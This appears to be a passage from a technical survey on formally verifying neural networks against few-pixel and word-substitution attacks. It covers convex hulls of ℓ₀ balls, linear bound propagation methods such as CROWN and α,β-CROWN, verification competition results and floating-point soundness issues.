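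This corresponds to using P without D. P lets one pixel of an image move t times as far as its range allows, and the stretched simplex lets one word move t times the distance to any of its synonyms.

The on/off variables show that the exact hull has a short description here too. Each point in the stretched simplex or the exact hull is a sum of the changes that the substitutes make to the embedding, each multiplied by a weight of at least 0. The stretched simplex requires only that all the weights together sum to at most t. For the exact hull, the weights on the substitutes for any one word must also sum to at most 1, because a sentence cannot contain two substitutes in the same place. This adds only one inequality per word. The trading argument still works, because the two fractional weights belong either to the same word, whose total the trade doesn't change, or to two words whose totals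 can both rise or fall. The simplex still has a practical advantage for the method that Huang and colleagues used. They run each corner through the network's first layer, record the lowest and highest value of every neuron, and continue with boxes from there. This is quick for the simplex, which has M + 1 corners, but impossible for the exact hull, which has exponentially many.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, the paper that introduced auto_LiRPA, avoid describing the hull at all. Their verifier needs only the minimum of a linear function over the allowed sentences. They compute it by dynamic programming, which builds up the answer one word at a time. For the first i words with j replacements, the lowest value is the smaller of two numbers:

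- the lowest value for i − 1 words with j replacements, plus the contribution of word i as it stands;
- the lowest value for i − 1 words with j − 1 replacements, plus the lowest contribution among the substitutes for word i.

After the last word, the answer is the lowest value for any number of replacements from 0 to t. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its hull, so this is also the exact minimum over the hull. If replacing each word of a three-word sentence can lower the function by at most 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, two replacements can lower it by at most 1.4. Over the stretched simplex, the function can fall by 1.8, because the second word can move twice the distance to its best substitute.

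Xu and colleagues' experiments on sentiment classification show how much the budget matters. A Transformer with ordinary training classified 82.0% of the test sentences correctly. The tightest linear bounds verified 65.0% of the sentences against one replaced word and 38.7% against six. Interval bounds, which propagate a plain range for each neuron, verified 0.6% at every budget from one to six. This flat result is consistent with an enclosure that lets every word change whatever the budget. On an LSTM with ordinary training, no method verified more than 0.6% of the sentences, so tight input bounds do not help if the bounds inside the network are too loose.

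Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen apply their theorem to words by replacing each word's list of substitutes with the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and all its substitutes. Their multi-channel hull is then exact for the boxes but not for the words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), which uses the same kind of box, notes that it can be loose compared with the hull of the word vectors. For example, if a word has the embedding (0, 0) and its only synonym has (1, 1), the hull is a diagonal line, while the box is the whole square, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). With realistic embeddings of hundreds of numbers, nearly all the corners of the box correspond to no word. The weights on individual substitutes avoid this error because they always give a point in the hull of the actual word vectors. The problem does not arise for pixels, because every value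 in the box is a colour that the attacker can choose.

### Earlier hulls of sparse vectors

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers worked with the same geometry long before it was used to verify networks. A vector is sparse if most of its entries are 0, and sparse models are easier to interpret because they use few variables. Optimisation problems that directly limit the number of non-zero entries are hard to solve, so researchers use a convex substitute, usually the ℓ₁ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

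Zass and Shashua (2006), in *Nonnegative Sparse PCA*, look for a few directions that capture most of the variation in a data set, with weights that are never negative and mostly 0. They first subtract a penalty proportional to the number of non-zero weights, then replace this number with the sum of the weights. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen cite the paper for the point that the ℓ₁ ball is the tightest of the familiar convex balls around sparse vectors, but it contains no hull theorem. No such theorem could be useful without a limit on the size of each weight. A vector with one non-zero entry, such as (10, 0, 0), can have an entry of any size, so the convex hull of all vectors with one non-zero entry is the entire space.

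*Sparse Prediction with the k-Support Norm* (Argyriou, Foygel and Srebro, 2012) makes this point. It also states that the hull of the vectors with at most k non-zero entries, all between −1 and 1, is the set of vectors whose entries are between −1 and 1 and whose absolute values sum to at most k. With k = t, this is the theorem that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen published thirteen years later, for the case where the original is in the centre of its range. Argyriou and colleagues mention the result in their introduction without a proof, then turn to their main case, where the whole vector has a Euclidean length of at most 1.

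For entries between −1 and 1, the hull is exactly the intersection of the two obvious convex enclosures, the box and the ℓ₁ ball. For vectors of length at most 1, the obvious enclosures are the ℓ₂ ball of radius 1 and the ℓ₁ ball of radius √k, but their intersection is larger than the hull whenever k is more than 1 and smaller than the number of entries. With k = 2, the vector (0.9, 0.25, 0.25) lies in both balls, since its length is about 0.97 and its entries sum to 1.4, just below √2. But the function 0.9w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ equals 1.06 there and never exceeds 1.03 on vectors of length at most 1 with at most two non-zero entries, so no average of such vectors can equal (0.9, 0.25, 0.25). The true hull is the unit ball of the k-support norm. Argyriou and colleagues prove that the intersection exceeds the hull by less than a factor of √2 in any direction. They also compute the norm in about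 the time it takes to sort the entries, although the hull combines an enormous number of choices of k entries.

*Convexification of Permutation-Invariant Sets and an Application to Sparse PCA* (2019) proves the form of the hull when all entries share a bound r, in which case the condition on the sum becomes ‖x‖₁ ≤ rk. The proof relies on a general theorem about sets that stay the same when entries are swapped. Pixels with different original values cannot be swapped, because they can increase or decrease by different amounts. *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) gives a more general method, which projects a set onto every choice of k coordinates and takes the closed convex hull of the union of the projections. Applied to the box D with the original image at the origin, this method produces the hull of the ℓ₀ ball wherever the original lies in its range. It guarantees that the extreme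 points are sparse, but a verifier also needs an inequality to determine which images are in the hull.

Robust optimisation came even closer to the few-pixel setting. In *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, Goerigk and Schöbel (2015) describe an approach that Bertsimas and Sim introduced in 2004. Each coefficient in a planning problem can deviate from its expected value by up to a fixed amount in either direction, but at most Γ coefficients deviate at once. The possible coefficients form an ℓ₀ ball in a box, centred on the expected values, with Γ in place of t. Goerigk and Schöbel note that replacing this set with its convex hull, a polyhedron, does not change which plans are safe.

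The same field has a formulation closely related to the on/off derivation. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) uses costs that can only rise, multiplies each possible increase by a variable between 0 and 1, and requires these variables to sum to at most Γ. This is the relaxed encoding for a black image. *Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty* (2023) notes that the versions with on/off and fractional variables are equivalent when Γ is a whole number.

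By 2025 the hull was known for an original value at the centre or at the end of its range. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen released their theorem in November 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. It covers the cases in between, where a pixel has more room in one direction than in the other, as most grey pixels do. Rescaling the axes is not enough to derive these cases from the centred one, because the factor differs above and below the original value, and a rescaling with such a kink need not turn a hull into a hull. They also added the version for several channels, formulas for the volumes, and the connection to neural network verifiers. In discussing related work, they compare the theorem only with research on verifying networks, where Huang and colleagues had called the corresponding hull infeasible to work with. The theorem takes only a few lines to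 prove given the on/off encoding, so its value lies less in its mathematical difficulty than in giving verifiers an exact target for their bounds.

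## How linear bound propagation works

Linear bound propagation computes a guaranteed lower bound on each margin. It goes through the network from the first layer to the last and finds, for each neuron, a range that contains the neuron's input for every image in the input set. It then uses that range to enclose the neuron's activation function between two straight lines. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the standard versions for ReLU networks. Boxes are the easiest input sets to work with because each pixel varies independently.

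### Two lines around each neuron

The input of a first-layer neuron is a linear function of the image, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Over a box, this function is smallest when each pixel with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and each pixel with a negative weight is at the top, and largest when these are reversed. Turning a linear function into a numerical bound is called concretisation, and over a box it is exact.

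Suppose the input a of a neuron lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, the neuron is active for every image in the set and its output is a. If u is zero or less, its output is 0. Both cases are exactly linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

ReLU(a) ≥ αa, for some slope α between 0 and 1.

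The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line runs through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. CROWN and DeepPoly set α to 0 if |l| is at least u, and to 1 otherwise, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes. This choice leaves the smaller area between the lines, since the area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and |l|(u − l)/2 for α = 1.

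### Substituting back to the pixels

The lines bound each neuron's output in terms of its input, and that input is a linear function of the outputs one layer earlier. The verifier can therefore start from any later neuron, or from a margin, and replace the outputs of one layer at a time until the bound depends only on the pixels. For a lower bound, it replaces each output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. For an upper bound, it does the reverse.

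Take an image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and a network with two hidden neurons. Their inputs are

a₁ = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and a₂ = 4x₁ − 4x₂,

and the margin is m = ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂) + 2.

1. **Ranges.** Over the box, a₁ runs from −1 at (0, 0) to 5 at (1, 1), and a₂ runs from −4 at (0, 1) to 4 at (1, 0). Both neurons are unstable.
2. **Lines.** The first neuron has a positive coefficient in m, so it needs a lower line. Since 5 is more than 1, the slope is 1 and ReLU(a₁) ≥ a₁. The second has a negative coefficient and needs its upper line, ReLU(a₂) ≤ 4(a₂ + 4)/8 = a₂/2 + 2.
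3. **Substitution.** m ≥ (4x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − (2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) + 2 = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.
4. **Concretisation.** Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum over the box is at (0, 0), where the function equals −1.

The verifier returns "unknown", although the margin m is never below 1. When x₁ ≤ x₂, the second neuron is inactive and m is at least 2. Otherwise m is at least (4x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − (4x₁ − 4x₂) + 2 = 1 + 6x₂, which is at least 1. The margin equals 1 at the image (1, 0).

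Interval bound propagation is simpler and usually looser. It keeps only a range for each neuron, here [0, 5] and [0, 4] for the two outputs, and combines the worst ends, which gives m ≥ 0 − 4 + 2 = −2. No image reaches this bound, because the second neuron outputs 4 only for the image (1, 0), where the first outputs 3 rather than 0. Back-substitution gives a tighter bound because it writes both neurons in terms of the same pixels and adds the coefficients before taking the minimum.

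In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the four steps for every hidden layer. It substitutes each neuron's input back to the pixels, concretises the result twice to get l and u, draws the neuron's lines, and moves on to the next layer. It bounds the margins last. Hidden neurons take up most of the computation because each needs its own substitution, and large networks have millions of them. Graphics processors can handle the neurons of one layer in parallel.

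### Why the bounds hold for every image in the set

The soundness proof shows, by induction over the layers, that each neuron's input stays within its computed range for every image in the input set.

In the first layer, the claim holds because the ranges are the minimum and maximum of a linear function over the set. Now suppose it holds for the first k layers. Every ReLU output in those layers then lies between its two lines for every image in the set, because the lines are valid over the whole range. Replacing an output with its lower line where its coefficient is positive, or with its upper line where it is negative, never increases an expression. Substituting back from a neuron in layer k + 1 therefore gives a linear function of the pixels that is never larger than the neuron's true input. The minimum of this function over the set is a valid l, and the same argument with the lines exchanged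 gives a valid u. So the claim holds for layer k + 1 and, by induction, for every layer. Substituting back from the margins then gives valid lower bounds on them.

The argument uses the input set only when it minimizes or maximizes a linear function over that set. Verifying a network on a new kind of set therefore requires only a new formula for that step, and the lines and the substitution stay the same. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the whole bound as one formula, in which the input set appears only in one term, the maximum of a linear function over the set. The paper assumes that the set is convex, but the induction does not need this, so the bound holds for the nonconvex ℓ₀ ball as well as for a box.

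The new formula affects every layer, because the hidden ranges depend on it too. In the example, suppose the original image is black and the attacker may change only one pixel. The largest value of a₁ then falls from 5 to 3, because reaching 5 takes two white pixels. The smaller range brings the upper line closer to the graph. In FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues concretise over the ball before enclosing each activation, and again at the margins.

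### Choosing better slopes and splitting neurons

The rule for the lower slope looks only at the area between the lines, not at the margin that the verifier is trying to bound. In the example, a general slope α for the first neuron gives

m ≥ (4α − 2)x₁ + (2α + 2)x₂ − α.

With α = 1 the minimum is −1, and with α = 0 it is −2, no better than interval bounds. With α = ½ the coefficient of x₁ is zero and the minimum rises to −½. Older methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ give the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Here that slope is 5/6 and the bound is −0.83, which is tighter than CROWN's, although CROWN generally verifies more.

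α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. The slopes also affect the ranges of later hidden neurons, and α-CROWN can optimise those ranges together with the final bound.

When the best slopes are not enough, a verifier can split the problem on a neuron, considering separately the images for which it is active and those for which it is inactive. The neuron is linear in each case. Splitting on the second neuron settles the example:

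- If a₂ ≤ 0, its output is 0 and m = ReLU(a₁) + 2, which is at least 2.
- If a₂ ≥ 0, its output is a₂, and the lower line of the first neuron gives m ≥ 1 + 6x₂, which is at least 1.

Both bounds are positive, so the margin is positive on the whole box. For larger networks, branch and bound repeats this step, splitting any case that the bounds fail to prove. In the worst case it has to fix every unstable neuron, and each one can double the number of cases.

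When we split on the first neuron, the bound is loose unless it uses the condition that defines each case. If a₁ ≤ 0, the first output is 0 and the upper line of the second neuron gives m ≥ −2x₁ + 2x₂. Over the whole box, this has a minimum of −2 at (1, 0), but a₁ is 3 there, so that image is outside the case. β-CROWN uses the condition by adding βa₁ to the expression, with β ≥ 0. Since a₁ is never positive in this case, the added term cannot raise the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = ½ it becomes 3x₂ − ½, whose minimum is −½. The case a₁ ≥ 0, with βa₁ subtracted instead, gives the same bound. Splitting on the first neuron is therefore no better than choosing good slopes, while splitting on the second finishes the proof, so branch and bound depends heavily on which neuron it picks.

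Such conditions take little extra computation to handle because they only change the coefficients of a linear function, and the concretisation step stays the same. This branching divides the images according to the network's neurons, whereas CoVerD and FocusBranch divide them according to which pixels change.

### The relaxation barrier

In the example, different slopes give lower bounds of −1 and −½ on the margin, but no slope gives more than −½. The tightest convex region around a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines for α = 0 and α = 1. For the image (¼, 0), a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, and the triangle allows the second neuron to output anything from 1 to 2.5. An output of 2.5 makes the margin 0 − 2.5 + 2 = −½, so no method that allows every point in the triangles can give a lower bound above −½.

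Salman and colleagues prove that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including CROWN, DeepPoly and others that start from a dual form of the problem. None of these verifiers can give a tighter bound than the linear programme that uses all the triangles at once. To find out how much this matters in practice, the researchers solved that programme for every hidden neuron as well as for the margins. The experiments ran on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 processor-years.

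The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, when every pixel may change by up to the stated amount. The first percentage column gives the share of images that MILP found to be misclassified or vulnerable, and the others give the share that each method failed to prove robust. The MILP solver had a one-hour time limit.

| Training | Change per pixel | Known failures | Unproved by MILP | Unproved by the full linear programme | Unproved by quick linear bounds |
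|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the second network, MILP proved robustness on at least 27% of the test images that the best relaxation could not settle. Better slopes alone could not prove these images robust. The barrier has little effect on the third network because it was trained with such linear bounds. How much a relaxation loses therefore depends strongly on how the network was trained.

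Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. The triangle describes a neuron's output in terms of its total input a, and so discards how the separate inputs produced that total. They instead find the convex hull of the output together with all the separate inputs, assuming that these inputs vary over a box. For the second neuron of the example, this gives two upper bounds,

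ReLU(a₂) ≤ 4x₁ and ReLU(a₂) ≤ 4 − 4x₂.

The usual upper line, 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2, is the average of these bounds. Using the first bound instead gives m ≥ (4x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − 4x₁ + 2 = 1 + 2x₂, which proves robustness without splitting.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many bounds of this kind. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find, in time proportional to the number of inputs, the bound that a given point violates most. Their fast algorithm starts with the usual line, finds the point where the bound is lowest, replaces lines that this point violates, and repeats. In their experiments, it verified more than the full triangle programme could. However, the extra inequalities use each input's range separately. In the first layer of a few-pixel problem, those ranges form the bounding box again, so the inequalities are sound but do not use the pixel budget.

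Other methods enclose several neurons together, or replace the problem with a semidefinite programme, which uses a different kind of convex constraint. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines slope optimisation with branching, and also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that link several neurons. For smaller networks, it can instead pass its ranges to a MILP solver. Branching also overcomes the barrier, because the triangles disappear from each case once the neurons are fixed.

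### How far the methods scale on boxes

The best comparison comes from an annual competition that runs all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, an input set, a property to prove and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that it won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems settled.

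The largest image classifier in the main track is VGG16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 colour photographs with 200 classes, it proved 139 of 200 cases and found counterexamples in 38, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. The benchmark leaves out cases that plain CROWN can prove, so those that remain are harder than average.

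Small vision Transformers were harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The benchmark leaves out images on which an attack had already succeeded, and its designers warn that it may therefore not expose unsound verifiers.

One entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching if none of them settles the problem. The table compares its proofs with those of α,β-CROWN on benchmarks where both took part, to show how much branching contributes.

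| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN proofs | SuperSimple proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware images | 150 | 121 | 120 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 25 | 21 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 186 | 139 | 54 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 418 | 161 |
| ReLU-splitter (networks altered to have more unstable neurons) | 120 | 96 | 28 |

Bounds without branching prove nearly everything that α,β-CROWN can on the first two benchmarks, but well under half as much on the other three. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so part of the difference may come from hardware.

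Even with branching, a verifier can run out of time. Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks trained specifically to be verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images. The timeout rate was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network when each input pixel value could change by up to 2/255.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses an ℓ₀ ball. The closest is VGG16, where some properties let only one or a few pixels change. But the benchmark's designer chose those pixels at random beforehand, so each input set is a box with a few free values. Proving such a property doesn't rule out attacks on other pixels. The competition's format allows a union of boxes, but a five-pixel ball around an MNIST image would need trillions of them. The scores therefore measure how well general verification methods work,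 and few-pixel verification needs its own experiments.

### Rounding errors

The soundness proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Rounding can cause errors in both the verifier and the deployed network.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly's method on graphics processors, offers this sound arithmetic. The concretisation rule that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added to GPUPoly needs the same safeguard, because summing pixel contributions also involves rounding. Many tools have lacked adequate safeguards against rounding error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims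 about an existing network. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers.

The second problem remains even if the verifier rounds carefully. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network with exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on a particular machine. The ideal and running networks can give different outputs because the order of additions affects rounding. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and rounds down, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

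Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack by building networks with hidden parts that detect the order or precision of the machine's operations and change the classification in a chosen environment. The ideal network behaves correctly, so a proof about it can be valid even though the deployed network fails on most inputs. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse the ideal network instead of the deployed one.

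These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the result does not mean that ordinary proofs usually fail in deployment. Rounding normally shifts an ordinary network's scores only slightly, so a margin bound well above zero is safer than one just above it. But a fixed safety buffer cannot protect against a network designed to amplify rounding differences. Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute, since a verifier has to cover every order of operations the machine might use.

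Rounding can also break properties that a relaxation relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a smooth activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Tools that analyse the program code can model such effects, but they do not scale well to large networks. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that someone has run a network correctly, instead accepts results that agree within a set tolerance for each operation.

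The competition has faced the same problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but its answer does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

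## Computing bounds over the ℓ₀ ball

To apply linear bound propagation to few-pixel attacks, a verifier needs the minimum and maximum of a linear function over the ℓ₀ ball. Each pixel affects a linear function separately, so the verifier can compute how much each pixel alone can change the function and then pick the t pixels with the largest effects. It does not have to go through the ball's flat pieces, which can number in the trillions.

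### The top-t rule

Let f be a linear function of a grey image with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Its value at any image y is its value at the original plus the effect of each change:

f(y) = f(x̄) + w₁(y₁ − x̄₁) + … + wₙ(yₙ − x̄ₙ).

If pixel i can take values from aᵢ to bᵢ, its term is most extreme at one end of that range. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen define the pixel's minimum and maximum contributions as

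dᵢ⁻ = min( wᵢ(aᵢ − x̄ᵢ), wᵢ(bᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ),

dᵢ⁺ = max( wᵢ(aᵢ − x̄ᵢ), wᵢ(bᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ).

Changing pixel i alone can lower f by at most |dᵢ⁻| and raise it by at most dᵢ⁺. Changing a black pixel with a positive weight cannot lower f, because the pixel cannot get darker, so its dᵢ⁻ is 0.

An image in the ball has at most t changed pixels, so at most t of the terms are non-zero, and each of those is at least dᵢ⁻. The function therefore cannot fall below f(x̄) plus the t lowest contributions. An attacker can reach this value by moving those t pixels to the ends of their ranges that lower f, so it is the exact minimum:

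min of f over the ball = f(x̄) + the sum of the t lowest dᵢ⁻,

max of f over the ball = f(x̄) + the sum of the t highest dᵢ⁺.

This top-t rule is also exact over the convex hull. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of images in the ball, so a linear function's value there is the same weighted average of its values at those images and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The ball's non-convexity therefore does not loosen the bound at this step. No other convex enclosure can give a better bound for the same linear function, since all of them contain the hull. The rule does not require knowing the hull's shape, and verifiers used versions of it years before the hull theorem appeared.

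The rule works however the verifier obtained the linear function, whether by substituting back from a later neuron to the pixels or by carrying linear functions forward from the pixels. It also works when an attacker can change only the pixels in a given block, but the verifier then ranks only those pixels. If the block has at most t pixels, the rule adds up all their contributions and gives the same bound as a box.

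### Bounds over the box, the polytope and the hull

The scaled distances uᵢ from the hull theorem let us compare the top-t rule with the bounds over the allowed box D and the scaled ℓ₁ polytope P. Moving pixel i by a scaled distance uᵢ in the direction that lowers f changes f by dᵢ⁻uᵢ. Minimizing f over each set therefore means choosing the distances within that set's limits that give the lowest sum of all dᵢ⁻uᵢ.

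| Set | Limits on the distances | Minimum of f |
|---|---|---|
| Box D | each at most 1 | f(x̄) + all the dᵢ⁻ |
| Polytope P | total at most t | f(x̄) + t times the lowest dᵢ⁻ |
| Hull D ∩ P | each at most 1, total at most t | f(x̄) + the t lowest dᵢ⁻ |

In the polytope, the lowest value comes from changing only the most effective pixel, by t times as much as its range allows. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this the t-times-top rule. In the hull, no pixel can move beyond its range, so the lowest value comes from changing t different pixels, each as far as its range allows.

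They illustrate the rules with f = 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, where pixel values run from −1 to 1, the original is (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and t = 2. At the original, f = −0.6 + 0 + 4.55 = 3.95. The contributions are:

| Pixel | Weight | Original value | dᵢ⁻ | dᵢ⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.3 | −1.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.65 | −11.55 | 2.45 |

The two lowest are −11.55 and −3, so the minimum over the ball is 3.95 − 14.55 = −10.6. The next table gives all the bounds and the points where f reaches them.

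| Set | Lower bound | Reached at | Upper bound | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box D | −12 | (−1, 1, −1) | 12 | (1, −1, 1) |
| ℓ₀ ball and its hull | −10.6 | (−0.3, 1, −1) | 9.55 | (1, −1, 0.65) |
| Polytope P | −19.15 | (−0.3, 0, −2.65) | 9.95 | (−0.3, −2, 0.65) |

Pixel 3 has by far the largest weight, but it is already close to the top of its range, so its maximum contribution is the smallest. Choosing the two pixels with the largest weights would give an upper bound of 3.95 + 3 + 2.45 = 9.4. That is below the true maximum of 9.55, so a verifier that ranked pixels by weight alone would be unsound.

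Here the polytope gives a worse lower bound than the box but a better upper bound. The lower bound is worse because pixel 3 can cause by far the largest decrease, and the polytope allows twice that decrease. The three possible increases are similar in size, so doubling the largest gives little more than adding the two largest. With t = 1, the polytope lies inside the box and its bound equals the top-t bound. For larger budgets, its bound can be up to t times as far from f(x̄) as the exact bound, and it reaches that factor when only one pixel affects f.

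Xu and colleagues describe this extreme case for text. If the first layer of a Transformer processes each word separately, each neuron in that layer depends on a single word. Allowing every word to change then moves the neuron only as far as that one word can, while the stretched simplex of Huang and colleagues moves it t times as far. Xu and colleagues therefore ignored the budget and let all the words change when computing interval bounds on their Transformers.

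Small differences in these ranges can determine whether a proof succeeds. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen make f the input of one of two hidden neurons in a small network and try to prove that the network's output is never negative on the ball. The proof fails with the t-times-top rule and with the box rule, which gives the output a lower bound of −1. The top-t rule raises the bound to 0.05, which proves the claim.

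### Earlier versions of the rule

The idea of adding up the t largest effects goes back to a 2020 paper on patch attacks, in which Chiang and colleagues introduced a version as a small change to interval bound propagation. For each neuron in the first layer, they take its input at the original image, then add the t largest absolute weights to get the upper bound and subtract them to get the lower bound. From the second layer on, they use ordinary intervals.

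A single pass through the network covers every choice of t pixels this way, whereas their method for patches needs a separate pass for each position. The bounds are loose, however, partly because the formula lets each pixel change by up to 1 in either direction, whatever its starting value. On a black image with values from 0 to 1 and t = 2, the function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ ranges from −3 to 9, but the formula gives −10 to 10.

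Each neuron's interval can also be based on a different set of t changed pixels. Take a black image with two pixels, t = 1, and a margin of 1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Each neuron can output 1 if the attacker turns its pixel white, so intervals give a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, even though the attacker can turn only one pixel white. If the verifier first substitutes back to the pixels, the margin becomes 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, and the top-t rule gives the correct minimum of 0.5.

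Xu and colleagues built auto_LiRPA around this kind of substitution. For an ordinary ℓₚ ball of radius ε around the original, with p at least 1, they concretise a linear function as

f(x̄) ± ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the bounds of a linear function are its value at the center plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For an ℓ₁ ball, the largest absolute weight replaces the sum. This dual-norm formula does not extend to p = 0, so the ℓ₀ ball needs a separate rule. Deng and colleagues credit auto_LiRPA with a closed-form rule that selects the pixels with the largest contributions.

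The dynamic programme that Xu and colleagues use for word replacements is also closely related. It fills in a table indexed by word position and number of replacements. But each word contributes separately to a linear function, just as each pixel does, so computing the largest decrease that replacing each word can cause and adding up the t largest gives the same minimum without the table.

According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, both versions from 2020 assume that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that each pixel has only one channel. Without these assumptions, the bounds can be unsound. In the three-pixel example above, where values run from −1 to 1, the formula of Chiang and colleagues would give a lower bound of 3.95 − 10 = −6.05, but an attacker can push the function down to −10.6. The 2025 version works for any number of channels and any range of values, even if the range differs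 between pixels.

### Colour images

In a colour image, a pixel's contribution is the sum of its three channels' contributions. A changed pixel counts only once toward the limit on changed pixels, and the attacker can move its red, green and blue values independently to whichever ends of their ranges lower the function most.

For example, suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.5, 1), with values from 0 to 1, and the function gives its channels the weights 3, −2 and 1. Setting red to 0 lowers the function by 0.6, and raising green to 1 and setting blue to 0 each lower it by 1. The pixel's minimum contribution is therefore −2.6, reached at the colour (0, 1, 0). The verifier computes this number for each pixel and then applies the top-t rule as before.

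The hull condition for colour images counts only the largest of the three scaled distances, while the contribution sums over all three channels. This is consistent because once one channel has moved all the way, the other two can also move all the way without using more of the budget.

A rule that counts channel values gives looser bounds than one that counts pixels, because it allows the three changed values to be in different pixels. Suppose three pixels each have one channel that can lower the function by 2 and two channels that can each lower it by 0.1. Changing one pixel lowers the function by at most 2.2, but changing any three values can lower it by up to 6.

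### How large the hull and the polytope are

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also calculate the volumes of the sets. For n grey pixels,

vol(P) = vol(D) · tⁿ / n!

vol(D ∩ P) = vol(D) · [ tⁿ − C(n,1)(t − 1)ⁿ + C(n,2)(t − 2)ⁿ − … ] / n!

where C(n,r) is the number of ways to choose r of the n pixels, and the sum stops before t − r reaches 0.

To derive them, we cut each set into 2ⁿ parts at the original image, according to whether each pixel goes up or down. Within one part, we replace each pixel's value with its scaled distance. The box becomes a cube with sides of length 1, and the hull becomes the part of the cube where the distances add up to at most t. This shape is the same for every part, so the hull takes up the same fraction of each part of the box. The volumes therefore depend on the box and the budget but not on the original image.

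That fraction is the probability that n random numbers, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, add up to at most t. Their sum has the Irwin–Hall distribution, so the formula for that distribution's probabilities gives the volume of the hull.

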